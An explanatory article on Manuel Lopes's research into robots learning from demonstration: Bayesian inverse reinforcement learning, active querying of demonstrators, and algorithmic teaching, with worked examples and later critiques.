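# Manuel Lopes on active learning of rewards and algorithmic teaching

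## Manuel Lopes and the problem of learning a goal by watching

Manuel Lopes is a machine learning and robotics researcher and an associate professor at Instituto Superior Técnico (IST), the engineering school of the University of Lisbon. Much of his work concerns machines that learn a task from a person's demonstrations, answers to questions or feedback. His 2006 doctoral thesis at IST, listed by the Institute for Systems and Robotics in Lisbon, was on robots that learn by imitation. According to LUMLIS, the Lisbon unit of the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), he has also been a researcher at VTT in Finland, a lecturer at Plymouth University in England and a researcher at INRIA, the French national institute for computer science. ELLIS lists him as a fellow in human-robot interaction. In 2022 he completed the *agregação*, a Portuguese academic qualification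 above the doctorate, according to INESC-ID, the Lisbon institute where he does his research.

Lopes does not appear to have spoken publicly about the risks of advanced AI. *Norms for Beneficial A.I.* (Fernandes, Santos and Lopes, 2020) is the closest of his papers to the subject. It simulates people choosing whether to use an AI system that gives them extra information about the payoffs of a game. Without regulation, purely selfish systems had the strongest advantage, even against a system that benefited both its user and everyone else. Some designs left non-users no worse off, but the simulated people would not have settled on them without outside rules.

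### A floor with six squares

Most of Lopes's work on learning from people starts with a machine that watches a person perform a task and then has to do the task itself, perhaps in a different room and with a different body. The difficulty is deciding what to take from the demonstration.

A simple example is a floor of six squares in two rows, with A, B, C on top from left to right, D, E, F beneath them, and a charging point on C. Researchers describe such a setting as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice with four parts. The states are the six squares. The actions are to step to a neighbouring square or to stay put. The third part is the probability that an action leads from one state to another. Here every step succeeds, though on a slippery floor a step to the right might succeed only nine times in ten. The last part is the reward function, which defines the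 task by giving each state a number. For the task "get to the charger and stay there", C gets 1 and every other square gets 0.

A policy assigns an action to each state. To find the best one, the learner adds up future rewards, discounting them by, say, a tenth for each step of delay. Standing on C for ever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Square B, one step away, is worth 9, and A is worth 8.1. Under the best policy, a person always moves towards the higher value, so someone who starts on A steps right twice and stops on C.

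If there is a low ledge between A and B, the person steps over it, but a robot on wheels cannot cross. A robot that copies the actions "right, right" stays stuck on A. A robot that has learned the reward function can redo the calculation with its own abilities and find a four-step detour through the bottom row. Square A is worth about 6.6 to the robot, less than it is to the person, but the charger is still worth the trip. The same holds if the robot can move as the person does but somebody has left a box on B.

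This is the argument for learning rewards instead of actions. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from the demonstrator's actions and looks for a reward function that explains them.

Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and so does adding the same constant to every square. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every action is then equally good. A more awkward case is a person who also wants to keep off F because the floor there is wet, so that F has a reward of −5. The walk from A to C is still the best one, so an observer can't tell from it that the person wants to avoid F.

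Probabilities remove some of this ambiguity. Lopes, Melo and colleagues (2009), in *A computational model of social-learning mechanisms*, used a variation of Bayesian IRL, a method that Ramachandran and Amir had published two years before. It treats the demonstrator as good at the task but imperfect. If Q(x, a) is the value of taking action a in state x and acting well from then on, the chance of seeing that action is

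L(x, a) = exp(η·Q(x, a)) / Σ exp(η·Q(x, b)),

where the sum runs over all the actions b open to the demonstrator, and η sets how closely the learner expects the demonstrator to follow the best policy. A prior over reward functions, multiplied by these chances, gives the posterior: the learner's probabilities over possible reward functions after it has seen the demonstration.

With η = 1 and the reward "1 on C", the person's first step has a probability of about 60% and the second about 57%, so the pair has a probability of about 34%. The all-zero reward makes every available action equally likely, so the pair's probability is one third times one quarter, or about 8%. This short walk is therefore roughly four times as likely if the person's goal is the charger as it is if the person is indifferent. But the reward with the wet square gives the walk exactly the same probability as "1 on C",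 because nothing the person did depended on F. Even a hundred repetitions of the walk would not separate these two goals, and the difference matters for the robot because it has to go through the bottom row.

### Recognising an action by its effect

A robot has to work out what a person did before it can infer anything from the demonstration, and early robot imitation did this at the level of movement. Lopes's page at Instituto Superior Técnico describes how a humanoid robot called Baltazar mimicked gestures. Software separated the person from the background, estimated the positions of the body, shoulder and hand, and translated them into movements of the robot's own arm. In an overview chapter, Lopes, Melo and colleagues (2010) placed this kind of copying at one end of a range, with imitation by way of objects in the middle and imitation by inferring goals at the other end.

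Montesano, Lopes, Bernardino and Santos-Victor turned to objects in *Learning Object Affordances* (2008). An affordance is what can be done with an object, and the paper models it as the link between the object, an action and the action's effect. The robot learns these links as a Bayesian network, a graph of the probabilistic relations between actions, object features such as shape or size, and effects such as motion. It learns them by interacting with objects itself, before anybody shows it a task.

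The useful property of such a network is that inference can run in either direction. To recognise an action from its effect, the robot applies Bayes's rule:

P(action | object, effect) ∝ P(effect | action, object) · P(action | object).

In a made-up example, a ball rolled away quickly in eight of ten trials when the robot tapped it and in one of ten when the robot tried to grasp it. The robot then sees a person's hand near a ball, and the ball rolls away quickly. If both actions were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the person tapped the ball is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%. To reproduce the effect, the robot uses the same numbers to pick the action most likely to cause it, which is also a tap. The probabilities change with a different object, so the best action may change too.

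In the experiment that Lopes's page describes, Baltazar copied the effects of a person's actions without having to follow the person's hand. This gets around the difference between their bodies, because a rolling ball is the same event whether a human arm or a robot arm caused it. However, the robot can recognise only actions that it knows and that affect the object differently. If the ball rolls the same way whether a person taps it with the left hand or the right, the network cannot distinguish the two taps.

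A robot that can reproduce an effect may still not know what the person was trying to achieve. In *Affordance-based imitation learning in robots* (2007), Lopes, Melo and Montesano therefore combined affordance learning with IRL on a real robot, Baltazar. The robot uses its learned affordances to recognise the person's actions, then infers the task they serve. Errors in the affordances can cause it to misrecognise actions and so infer the wrong task, a problem the paper addresses directly. IRL offers some protection because it can discount a mistaken action that conflicts with the goal suggested by the rest of the demonstration. The inferred task also depends on what the robot knows about the world and what restrictions apply, and this dependence is harder to remove. For instance, Baltazar inferred different tasks from the same demonstration depending on whether it treated intermediate steps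 as goals in their own right.

### Imitation, emulation and the learner's own preferences

Psychologists had been studying the same dependence in children and apes. They distinguish emulation, in which an observer reproduces the result it saw by any means, from imitation, in which it also copies the actions it takes to be part of the purpose. The 2009 social-learning model was an attempt to produce both with a single calculation. Lopes developed it with Melo and Santos-Victor, engineers who had worked with him on robots, and Ben Kenward, a psychologist at Uppsala.

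The model scores each action in three ways. QB expresses the learner's own baseline preferences, mainly for saving energy. QE measures how well the action reproduces the final state of the demonstration. QI measures how well it serves the demonstrator's intention, which the model infers with Bayesian IRL. An intention here may be a state to reach, an action to perform for its own sake, or both. The learner picks the action with the highest weighted sum:

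Q = λB·QB + λE·QE + λI·QI, with λB + λE + λI = 1.

A learner with all its weight on λB ignores the demonstration. All the weight on λE gives pure emulation, and all of it on λI gives pure imitation.

Lopes and colleagues illustrate the scores with a world of two states, X and Y, where actions A and B both lead from X to Y. The demonstrator uses A, but the learner prefers B. The baseline scores are 0 for A and 1 for B. The effect scores are 1 for each, since both actions reach Y. The intention scores are 1 for A and 0 for B, because the demonstrator could have used B and did not, which makes "reach Y by using A" a better explanation than "reach Y".

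With weights λB = 0.2, λE = 0.5 and λI = 0.3, action A scores 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and B scores 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, so the learner imitates. If some weight shifts from intention to effect, giving λE = 0.7 and λI = 0.1, A still scores 0.8 but B rises to 0.9, so the learner emulates. When both actions work equally well, the learner copies A if and only if λI exceeds λB. If A worked only nine times in ten, λI would have to exceed λB by more than a tenth of λE.

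The researchers compared the model with three well-known experiments. They mostly held λB at 0.2, moved weight from λE to λI in steps, and ran each condition 1,000 times.

Carpenter, Call and Tomasello (2005) showed infants an adult who moved a toy mouse across a table with a distinctive hop or slide. When the mouse ended up in a little house, the infants tended to put it there in their own way. They were much more likely to copy the hop or slide when there was no house. The simulated observer did the same, except when λE was close to zero, where it disregarded the final result and behaved the same in both conditions.

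In the more telling experiment, by Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002), an adult switched on a light panel by touching it with her forehead. When her hands were free, 69% of the 14-month-olds who watched later used their own foreheads. When she was holding a blanket around herself, 21% did. The model produces this difference at any λI above zero because the denominator of its likelihood formula sums over the actions available to the demonstrator. When her hands were free, she passed over an easier option, so using her forehead looks like part of her goal. When her hands were occupied, she had no such option, so her use of the forehead carries no information about what she wanted. Gergely's group had suggested that the infants might have inferred some advantage in using the head. The simulation reproduces the difference without assuming this, or even that the infants understood that the goal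 was to turn on the light.

This result is both promising and cautionary for anyone who wants machines to learn human goals. The inference is only as good as the learner's understanding of what the person could have done. A robot that failed to notice the blanket would reason soundly but wrongly conclude that the woman wanted to press the panel with her forehead.

Horner and Whiten (2005) varied what the observer knew. Their demonstrator poked a stick into the top of a box, which achieved nothing, and then into the front, which released a reward. Children of three and four copied both pokes whether the box was opaque or transparent. Chimpanzees copied both with the opaque box but largely dropped the useless one with the transparent box, where they could see that it did nothing. The simulation produced both pokes with the opaque box at every setting of the weights. With the transparent box,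 the useless poke became more common as λI rose. The researchers suggest one model for both species, with a higher λI for children.

How much this explains is open to doubt. The researchers give no method for choosing the weights, and they acknowledge that they do not explain why children should care so much about intentions; the model simply assigns children a high λI. They also drew the world model for each condition by hand, and some of the results follow from how they drew it. For example, the simulated observer always uses both holes of the opaque box because its world model contains no direct route to the reward. The simulations also reproduce only the direction of the difference between 69% and 21%, not the figures themselves.

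The model yields a prediction that nobody built into it. In a further run of the forehead experiment, the researchers set λE to zero, so that the observer gave no weight to the result itself, and gradually raised λI at the expense of λB. The observer at first did nothing, then touched the panel with its hand, and used its head only at higher values of λI. The middle stage is a compromise between copying and saving effort, although it looks like emulation. Lopes and colleagues propose looking for it in children, using a dull task and a demonstrator who becomes more and more engaging. If they are right, an experimenter who sees a child reproduce only the result cannot conclude that the child cares about the result.

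When several goals explain a demonstration equally well, the simulated observer picks one at random. That is tolerable in a model of infants, but a robot facing a wet floor would do better to ask. In the same year, Lopes, Melo and Montesano published a method for choosing what to ask.

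## The 2009 paper on asking a demonstrator for informative actions

In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to ask for instead of taking whatever examples it is given. Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to IRL. Their learner starts from a short demonstration, picks a state and asks the demonstrator for the right action there. It adds the answer to the demonstration, updates its beliefs and picks another state. The aim is to learn the reward function as accurately as other methods do while taking less of the demonstrator's time.

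### How the learner picks a question

As in the social-learning model, the demonstrator is good but imperfect, and makes minor mistakes often but serious ones rarely. To calculate Q, the learner must already know how actions lead from state to state.

There are far too many possible reward functions to list, so the learner samples N of them from the posterior. It takes a random walk over a grid of reward functions, accepting or rejecting each step according to the posterior probabilities of the old and new positions. More probable reward functions therefore appear more often in the sample.

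The learner then computes the policy for each of the N sampled reward functions, which gives N probabilities for every action in every state. If these probabilities are nearly the same, the learner can already predict what the demonstrator would do, whichever reward function is the true one. The demonstrator's answer would help in states where the probabilities vary widely.

To measure the scatter, Lopes and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into K equal bins and count the share μ of the list that falls into each. The entropy of these shares is zero when everything lands in one bin, and it grows as the list spreads out. The score of a state is the average over its |A| actions:

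H(x) = −(1/|A|) Σₐ Σₖ μ(x, a, k) · log μ(x, a, k).

The learner asks about the state with the highest score.

Suppose the robot on the six-square floor has narrowed the person's goal to two equally likely candidates, reaching the charger on C or reaching it while avoiding the wet square F. The two goals have the same best actions everywhere except on E. From E, a person who only wants the charger can go up through B or right through F, and picks each with probability one half. A person who minds the wet floor always goes up. With ten bins, the probability of "up" falls into a different bin for each goal, and so does the probability of "right", so each of these actions has an entropy of one bit. "Left" and "stay" have zero entropy. Square E therefore scores half a bit and every other square scores zero, so the robot asks about E.

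How much the robot learns depends on the answer. With η = 1, a step to the right lowers the odds of the wet-floor goal relative to the other by a factor of more than 50. A step up raises them by a factor of only about 1.6, so the robot might have to ask again.

### Why the score ignores the rewards themselves

Uncertainty about rewards is less useful for choosing where to ask, although it seems more natural to measure because the learner is trying to find the reward function. The posterior is a distribution over whole reward functions, so its spread doesn't indicate where to ask. A learner can also be very unsure about the rewards in a state where the demonstrator's answer is already certain, such as the 2009 paper's example of a state with only one available action.

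Even if the learner knew the demonstrator's whole policy, it would still be uncertain about some features of the rewards, such as whether the same constant had been added to all of them, and no question about actions could settle this. The score measures the uncertainty that questions can remove, which comes from not having seen what the demonstrator does in certain states.

The order of the steps matters too. A simpler rule would average the sampled policies and then take the entropy of the average. That rule gives its highest score to states where all actions are equally good, although there is nothing to learn there. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) showed that a 2023 method of this kind kept querying a "jail" cell that no action could leave, and learned nothing useful. Under the 2009 rule the jail scores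 zero, because every sampled policy gives all actions there the same probability.

### What the simulations found

In the first test, the states are 21 points on a line from −1 to 1, and the only actions are to step left or right. The learner knows that the reward has the form θ₁(x − θ₂)², but not the values of θ₁ and θ₂. The true reward is −(x − 0.15)², so its peak lies between the points 0.1 and 0.2. The six starting demonstrations cover only the edges, with steps right at −1.0, −0.9 and −0.8 and steps left at 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. They show that the reward has a peak, not a trough, somewhere between −0.8 and 0.8.

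In the run that Lopes and colleagues describe, the learner asked about 0, then 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. The best actions there are right, left, right and left, so the peak lies between 0.1 and 0.2. The researchers point out that this is roughly bisection, the method of repeatedly halving an interval. It is also as quick as bisection, because the starting demonstrations leave 16 gaps between neighbouring points where the best action could switch from right to left, and four yes-or-no answers are the fewest that can always identify one of 16. Only a teacher who already knew where the peak was could do better, by showing the actions at 0.1 and 0.2.

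Lopes and colleagues ran two tests on grids to measure how many samples a learner saves by choosing which states to ask about instead of picking them at random. The first grid had 15 × 15 cells, and the learner knew that exactly one was the goal. On average over 50 trials, a learner that chose its questions needed about a third as many samples as one that asked at random to reach the same accuracy. The second grid had 10 × 10 cells, each with its own independent reward between 0 and 1. Over 50 trials, choosing the questions had no clear advantage. They concluded that the extra computation outweighed any small gain.

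The difference is how much the learner can infer about other cells from an answer in one. If there is a single goal among 225 cells, a step to the right from the middle of the grid rules out every goal in the left half and the middle column. Eight answers that each halved the remaining possibilities would be enough to find the goal. If each cell's reward can vary independently, any combination of actions across the grid is the best policy under some reward function. The learner can then infer little about one cell from an answer in another, so it has to ask about nearly all of them, whatever the order.

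The most important result for learning what people want is that well-chosen questions saved effort only when the learner already knew a good deal about the form of the goal. The experiments did not examine the risk that the learner's assumptions about that form are wrong. If there had been two goal cells, a learner certain that there was one could have reached a wrong answer just as quickly.

Both grid tests used a faster variant of the method, which finds the most likely reward function and samples only near it. On a grid of 100 cells, the variant solved about 70 MDPs instead of about 12,000, but it can miss a quite different reward function that explains the demonstration equally well. The demonstrators were also all simulated, so the tests don't show whether people can give good answers about isolated states.

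Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, added a theory of how many questions such a learner needs. Their learner has a finite list of candidate reward functions, each with a probability. In the basic version, it asks about the state where the action most favoured by the candidates has the least support. They proved that after t questions the probability of settling on the wrong reward function is at most |H|·(1 − λ)^t, where |H| is the number of candidates and λ depends on the noise in the answers and on how well questions can divide the list. The number of questions needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The proof assumes that the true reward function is on the list, that each candidate has exactly one best action in each state (which their own test problems violate), and that the learner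 overestimates how often answers are wrong. It also requires that any two groups of states be connected by a chain of groups in which only one candidate's best actions differ between neighbouring groups. This condition fails when every policy is possible, and Melo and Lopes then see little hope of reducing the number of questions by more than a negligible amount. In a simulated driving task with 16,875 states, about ten questions were enough when the learner had 500 candidates that included the right one.

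### Does the rule ask about what it already knows?

Bajgar and colleagues argue that the 2009 rule can waste questions on states where the learner already knows the best action. Their example has two states with two actions each, and a demonstrator with β = 2 (their β is the η above). In one state, the first action is worth either 5 or 7, with equal probability, and the second is worth 1. The first action is better either way, so a question about this state can't improve the learner's choice. In the other state, each action is worth 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1, so either could be better. Bajgar and colleagues calculate an entropy of 1.0 for the state where the best action is known and 0.860 for the other, so the rule would pick the wrong state.

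However, the calculation leaves out the bins. In the state with the known answer, the demonstrator takes the better action with a probability of about 0.9997 if it is worth 5 and 0.99999 if it is worth 7. These probabilities fall in the same bin unless K is near 3,000. With K = 10, which Bajgar and colleagues used in their experiments, the state with the known answer scores zero and the other still scores 0.860, so the rule correctly selects the other state.

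The objection applies again when the values are less extreme. If the better action is worth 1.3 or 2.5 and the other is worth 1.0, the demonstrator takes the better one with probability 0.65 or 0.95. Those probabilities fall into different bins even with K = 10, so the state with the known answer again scores 1.0 and ranks first. But this happens only if the policies that the learner computes from its sampled rewards include the demonstrator's mistakes. If they always take the best action (greedy policies), the probability is 1 in both cases and the state scores zero.

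The 2009 paper does not specify whether it uses greedy or noisy policies. One of its captions refers to the "optimal action", and Melo and Lopes later wrote that, under the rule, the learner asks where it is most uncertain about the correct action. Both suggest greedy policies, but Bajgar and colleagues read the rule as using noisy ones. Their objection fails if the policies are greedy, and it does not apply to the 2013 rule, which counts only best actions.

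Even if the demonstrator's answers are noisy, the question about the known state may still be useful. A demonstrator who errs a third of the time probably loses little by erring, so repeated answers would help distinguish a value of 1.3 from one of 2.5. A robot deciding whether a reward is worth a long detour could use that information. Bajgar and colleagues distinguish learning the reward from producing a policy that performs well, and their objection concerns the second aim.

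Their experiments are stronger evidence against the 2009 rule than their example. They proposed two new rules. One picks the question with the highest expected information about the reward. The other, PAC-EIG, seeks information about whether the learner's current choice in each state is right, nearly right or wrong. They tested single-state questions on random grids, with 16 instances of each type. On 8 × 8 grids, both new rules left less uncertainty about the reward than the 2009 rule and led to lower regret, the value a learner loses by not following the best policy. A 2018 method by Brown, Cui and Niekum, which asks where the learner's policy risks losing the most, did about as well as the new rules.

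On 10 × 10 grids with only two possible starting points, the best method was a version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to cells the learner expects to visit. It reached zero regret by the fiftieth question.

Every cell in these grids had its own random reward. Lopes and colleagues had found no benefit from choosing questions in this setting, so it isn't surprising that their rule did poorly. But the 10 × 10 result suggests that their explanation was too pessimistic. Even if the learner can infer little about one cell from another, it can save questions by skipping cells it will hardly ever visit. The 2009 rule scores states without considering whether the learner will ever visit them.

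### From demonstrators to alignment

Bajgar and colleagues present active IRL as a contribution to AI alignment. They start from three principles in the computer scientist Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019): a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, it should be uncertain at first about what they are, and it should ultimately learn about them from human behaviour. Bayesian IRL is one way to apply these principles. The prior expresses the initial uncertainty, and the demonstrations supply the behaviour. They add questions partly to save human time and partly for safety. The risky situations in which people most need a machine to be reliable may be rare in ordinary demonstrations, so the learner has to ask about them.

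They also credit Lopes and colleagues with introducing active IRL, which agrees with the 2009 paper's claim to be the first of its kind. The claim is narrow. That same year, Chernova and Veloso published a system that let a robot ask a person what to do when it was unsure, but their robot learned which action to take in each situation rather than a reward function.

The evidence that the 2009 paper influenced later work is thinner than the evidence that it came first. Bajgar and colleagues use the 2009 rule as a baseline, but they build their own method on the general theory of Bayesian experimental design. They describe their guarantee as the first for active IRL with imperfect demonstrators, although Melo and Lopes had proved one in 2013 for a simpler kind of noise and under the assumptions above. Their reference list does not include that paper. The newer guarantee drops the restrictive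 condition on chains of states. It is useful for showing that the learner can't get stuck for ever, but its limit on the number of questions is very loose. For an 8 × 8 grid with five actions, with the tolerance from their experiments and a failure probability of 0.1, the formula allows about 15 trillion questions.

Later work has also changed what the learner asks for. A person would find it easier to drive for a while in a simulator than to label a series of unrelated snapshots. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of request in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier workshop paper with the same alignment framing. The learner learned more from a whole trajectory than from one action, but it learned still more when it could ask for the same number of actions separately. The better format therefore depends on how much effort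 each takes the person. The lead author was supported on that project partly by a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund and a visiting position at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, so the line of work has at least reached people who fund and study AI safety.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environment in which the demonstrator performs the task. This can reduce some of the uncertainty that the 2009 score could not, because reward functions that lead to the same behaviour in one environment may lead to different behaviour in another. In a test with sets of 100 mazes, a learner that chose its mazes did as well with 20 demonstrations as one that went through them in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes in which the goals were out of reach. The simulated demonstrator then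 moved at random, which showed that the reachable cells were all worth the same. When all the environments carried the same information about the reward, choosing among them did not help, much as in the 2009 grid with free rewards. Villin and colleagues mention the 2009 paper in one sentence of their survey of related work.

Developers of language models face a similar choice when they collect preferences, which are judgements about which of two answers is better. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing the pairs to judge, with a language model as the judge. One rule picked the pair whose comparison was most uncertain. Models trained directly on the resulting preferences improved by an average of 0.016 across four benchmarks, compared with 0.046 for random pairs. For training a separate reward model, the same rule did about as well as random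 choice. Two new rules, which favoured pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, raised the benchmark average by 0.120 and 0.127, and matched or beat earlier methods with as little as a sixth of the data. As in the grids of Bajgar and colleagues, asking the most uncertain question did not improve behaviour the most. Melikidze and colleagues took their framework from research on duelling bandits, a family of problems about learning from pairwise comparisons, so their work addresses the same problem as Lopes's but does not derive from it.

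## Choosing the best demonstrations to teach a task

A learner that asks questions has to work out what it is unsure of, but a teacher who already knows the task can skip that step. In the 2009 test on a line, two well-chosen examples would have taught the learner as much as its four questions did. Algorithmic teaching, also called machine teaching, is the study of how to compute the smallest set of examples from which a given learner will identify a given target.

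Researchers had applied algorithmic teaching only to classification, where each example is an object with a label. Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, extended it to tasks with many steps, which a teacher demonstrates to a learner that uses IRL. They intended it for software that trains people in skills such as flying or surgery, and for showing people how to teach robots.

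### How a demonstration rules out rewards

The teacher knows the reward function, a weighted sum of features of each state, such as the type of floor. The learner knows the features but not the weights. If the teacher takes action a in state s, the learner concludes that a is at least as good there as any alternative b:

w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0.

Here w is the list of weights, and μ(s, a) is the expected discounted total of each feature after the teacher takes action a in state s and then follows the best policy. Each inequality splits the space of possible weights in two and rules out one side.

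Suppose a delivery task has two reward weights, each between −1 and 1, so that the possible rewards fill a square. Fetching a parcel earns w₁, stepping on a wet tile earns w₂, and stepping on a dry tile earns nothing. There is no discounting. If a person fetches a parcel along a dry path when they could have left it, then w₁ ≥ 0, which leaves 1/2 of the square. If the person then chooses a dry path over one with a wet tile, w₂ ≤ 0 and 1/4 remains. Finally, the person crosses one wet tile to fetch a parcel they could have left. The total reward for doing so must be at least zero, so w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0, which leaves 1/8.

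A single demonstration could have done all of this. Suppose the person can stay put or reach a parcel by crossing either one wet tile or two. If they cross one, the learner infers that w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0 and w₂ ≤ 0, which together imply w₁ ≥ 0.

The 2012 algorithm searches for such demonstrations. It draws many weight lists at random and counts how many satisfy every inequality so far. It then adds the demonstration that reduces this count most, and repeats until the remaining fraction falls below a threshold. The method is greedy, meaning that it picks the best next demonstration without checking every possible combination, which would take far too long.

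Greedy choice has a known guarantee because a demonstration never eliminates more weights later in the sequence than it would have earlier. For a given number of demonstrations, the greedy set eliminates at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the fraction that the best possible set would eliminate. Cakmak and Lopes instead state the guarantee for G, the negative of the fraction that remains. That version can't be right, because if the best set leaves 10% of the weights, G is −0.10, and the printed inequality would require the greedy set to leave at most 6.3%, less than the best possible set leaves. The correct version allows the greedy set to leave up to 43%.

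Cakmak and Lopes tested the algorithm on two small maps. In Tasks 1 and 2, a robot has to reach a star on a map with two types of terrain. Both terrains carry the same penalty in Task 1, but the dark terrain carries a larger one in Task 2. Tasks 3 and 4 have two targets, a star and a diamond. The targets are equally valuable in Task 3, and the diamond is worth more in Task 4. The algorithm chose a single demonstration for each of Tasks 1 and 2, starting where two routes were about equally good. A path from there reveals much more about how the terrains compare than a path from a spot with one obvious route. Task 3 took more than one demonstration because a path to the star could also mean that the robot was avoiding the diamond.

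Another learner that saw equally correct demonstrations from random starting squares needed about 16 times as many to perform similarly in Tasks 1 and 2, and about 8 times as many in Tasks 3 and 4.

### What people choose to show

A person would presumably choose demonstrations better than at random. To find out how much better, Cakmak and Lopes recruited 80 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They split them into eight groups of ten, with one guided and one unguided group for each task. Participants chose only the starting square, and the software drew the best path from it, so nobody could perform the task badly. The guided groups read a short text that advised them to show all types of terrain and to prefer places where the alternatives were also good options.

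Without guidance, 5 of 40 participants taught optimally, compared with 17 of 40 with guidance. The table gives the average uncertainty, which is the fraction of possible weights that the demonstrations did not rule out.

| Task | Optimal teachers, unguided | Optimal teachers, guided | Uncertainty, unguided | Uncertainty, guided | Uncertainty, algorithm | p (unguided vs guided uncertainty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
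| 1 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.0006 | < 0.05 |
| 3 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.027 | 0.06 |

The effect in Task 3 is described as statistically significant in the paper's text, but the table lists p < 0.05 only for Task 2, and the test statistics are consistent with the table. With ten people in a group, the result for any single task is weak evidence. The increase from 5 to 17 optimal teachers across all four tasks is harder to attribute to chance.

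Most guided participants still did much worse than the algorithm. Some assumed that the longest path would be the most informative, some started too close to the goal, and others gave too few demonstrations. They knew the task exactly and could not make a wrong move, so demonstrating a task well clearly takes more than knowing it. The study measured the volume of weights that remained after their demonstrations, but did not test whether a robot would then do the task better.

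### Why a small volume can mislead

Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued against minimising volume, because a small volume does not guarantee a good policy. In the delivery example, 1/8 of the square remains after three inequalities. Suppose one parcel lies behind two wet tiles. Whether to fetch it depends on the sign of w₁ + 2w₂, which is positive for exactly half of the remaining weights. If instead no parcel lies behind more than one wet tile, the learner already knows all it needs. The right threshold therefore differs from task to task. A threshold that is too high stops the algorithm before the learner knows enough, and one that is too low keeps it running for ever.

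Volume is also hard to estimate when there are many features. If twenty inequalities each halve the space, about one weight list in a million satisfies them all, so a million random draws would include about one such list on average.

The third objection concerns ties. Suppose there is a third weight, w₃, for gravel, and that one path to a parcel crosses a wet tile while another crosses gravel. If the person demonstrates both paths from the same fork, the learner obtains w₂ ≥ w₃ and w₃ ≥ w₂, so the two weights are equal. The weights that satisfy this form a flat slice through a cube. Because the slice has no volume, the algorithm reports zero uncertainty and stops, although the learner may still be unable to tell whether a parcel is worth crossing a wet tile. With only two weights the problem would be small, because an equality leaves a line through the origin, and the points along it differ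 mainly in scale.

A teacher that picks at random among equally good actions makes this problem worse. The algorithm then favors ties because they reduce the volume most. Ties are common on grids. In Task 1 of the 2012 paper, for example, the chosen demonstration starts from a square where both routes are equally long.

Brown and Niekum's remedy starts from the policy the teacher wants the learner to have. It lists every inequality the weights must satisfy for this policy to be the best one, and drops those that the others imply. It then repeatedly adds the demonstration that establishes the most missing inequalities, until none is missing. This is a version of set cover, the problem of covering a list of items with as few sets as possible. On a delivery map where no parcel lies behind more than one wet tile, w₂ ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0 would be enough. The single demonstration described above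 establishes both, so the method would rightly stop with 1/8 of the square left.

They compared the methods on 20 random 9 × 9 grids with eight features, where each example was one action in one state. To avoid tuning a threshold, they ran the volume method until no further example reduced its estimate.

| Method | Examples chosen | States with a wrong action | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 draws | 5.15 | 31.4% | 568 s |
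| Volume, 1 million draws | 6.65 | 19.6% | 1,621 s |
| Volume, 10 million draws | 8.45 | 18.6% | 10,291 s |
| Set cover | 17.16 | 0.7% | 1 s |
| Random examples | 17.70 | 10.1% | – |

The volume method did worse than random examples mainly because it stopped with half as many, so the comparison does not show that its individual choices were bad. Comparing set cover with random examples is a fairer test of choosing examples carefully, because the two used a similar number. Set cover left 0.7% of states wrong, while random examples left 10.1%.

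Brown and Niekum also make a small mistake in their own guarantee. They give the factor 1 − 1/e for the number of demonstrations, but that factor applies to covering as many items as possible with a fixed number of sets. The standard result for covering every item is that a greedy method may need more sets than the minimum, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of items.

They also designed a learner that takes into account that a teacher chose its demonstrations. It favours reward functions under which the demonstrations are informative as well as correct, so it can learn from what the teacher left out. If a teacher never shows a wet tile, for example, the learner may infer that wet tiles don't matter. In a simulated ball-sorting task, it learned faster than ordinary Bayesian IRL when both were given demonstrations chosen by set cover. This approach could mislead the learner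 when the teacher is human, since only 5 of the 40 unguided participants in 2012 chose their demonstrations optimally.

Melo and Lopes (2021) later pointed out another weakness in *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners*. Both methods assume that the learner knows the teacher's policy, or can at least sample from it, even though the demonstrations are supposed to convey that policy. Without this, the learner can't calculate μ, which depends on what the teacher would do after the demonstrated action.

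### Teaching people, who may not learn as the model assumes

The larger assumption is that the teacher knows how the learner learns, which may not hold for people. In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021) showed 54 people two or three demonstrations in each of three grid games, then asked them for the best path in new layouts. People who saw the most informative demonstrations, as chosen by set cover, found the best path 61% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw moderately informative ones and 67% for those who saw less informative ones. The differences could be due to chance, but the theory predicts that more informative demonstrations improve performance. Participants also tended to rate the most informative demonstrations as the least informative. Some described memorising moves instead of working out what each feature was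 worth.

Changing how the demonstrations were presented worked better in a second study, with 108 people. On the hardest tests, people who saw uncluttered demonstrations with few changes from one to the next scored 45%, compared with 31% for those who saw cluttered and dissimilar ones.

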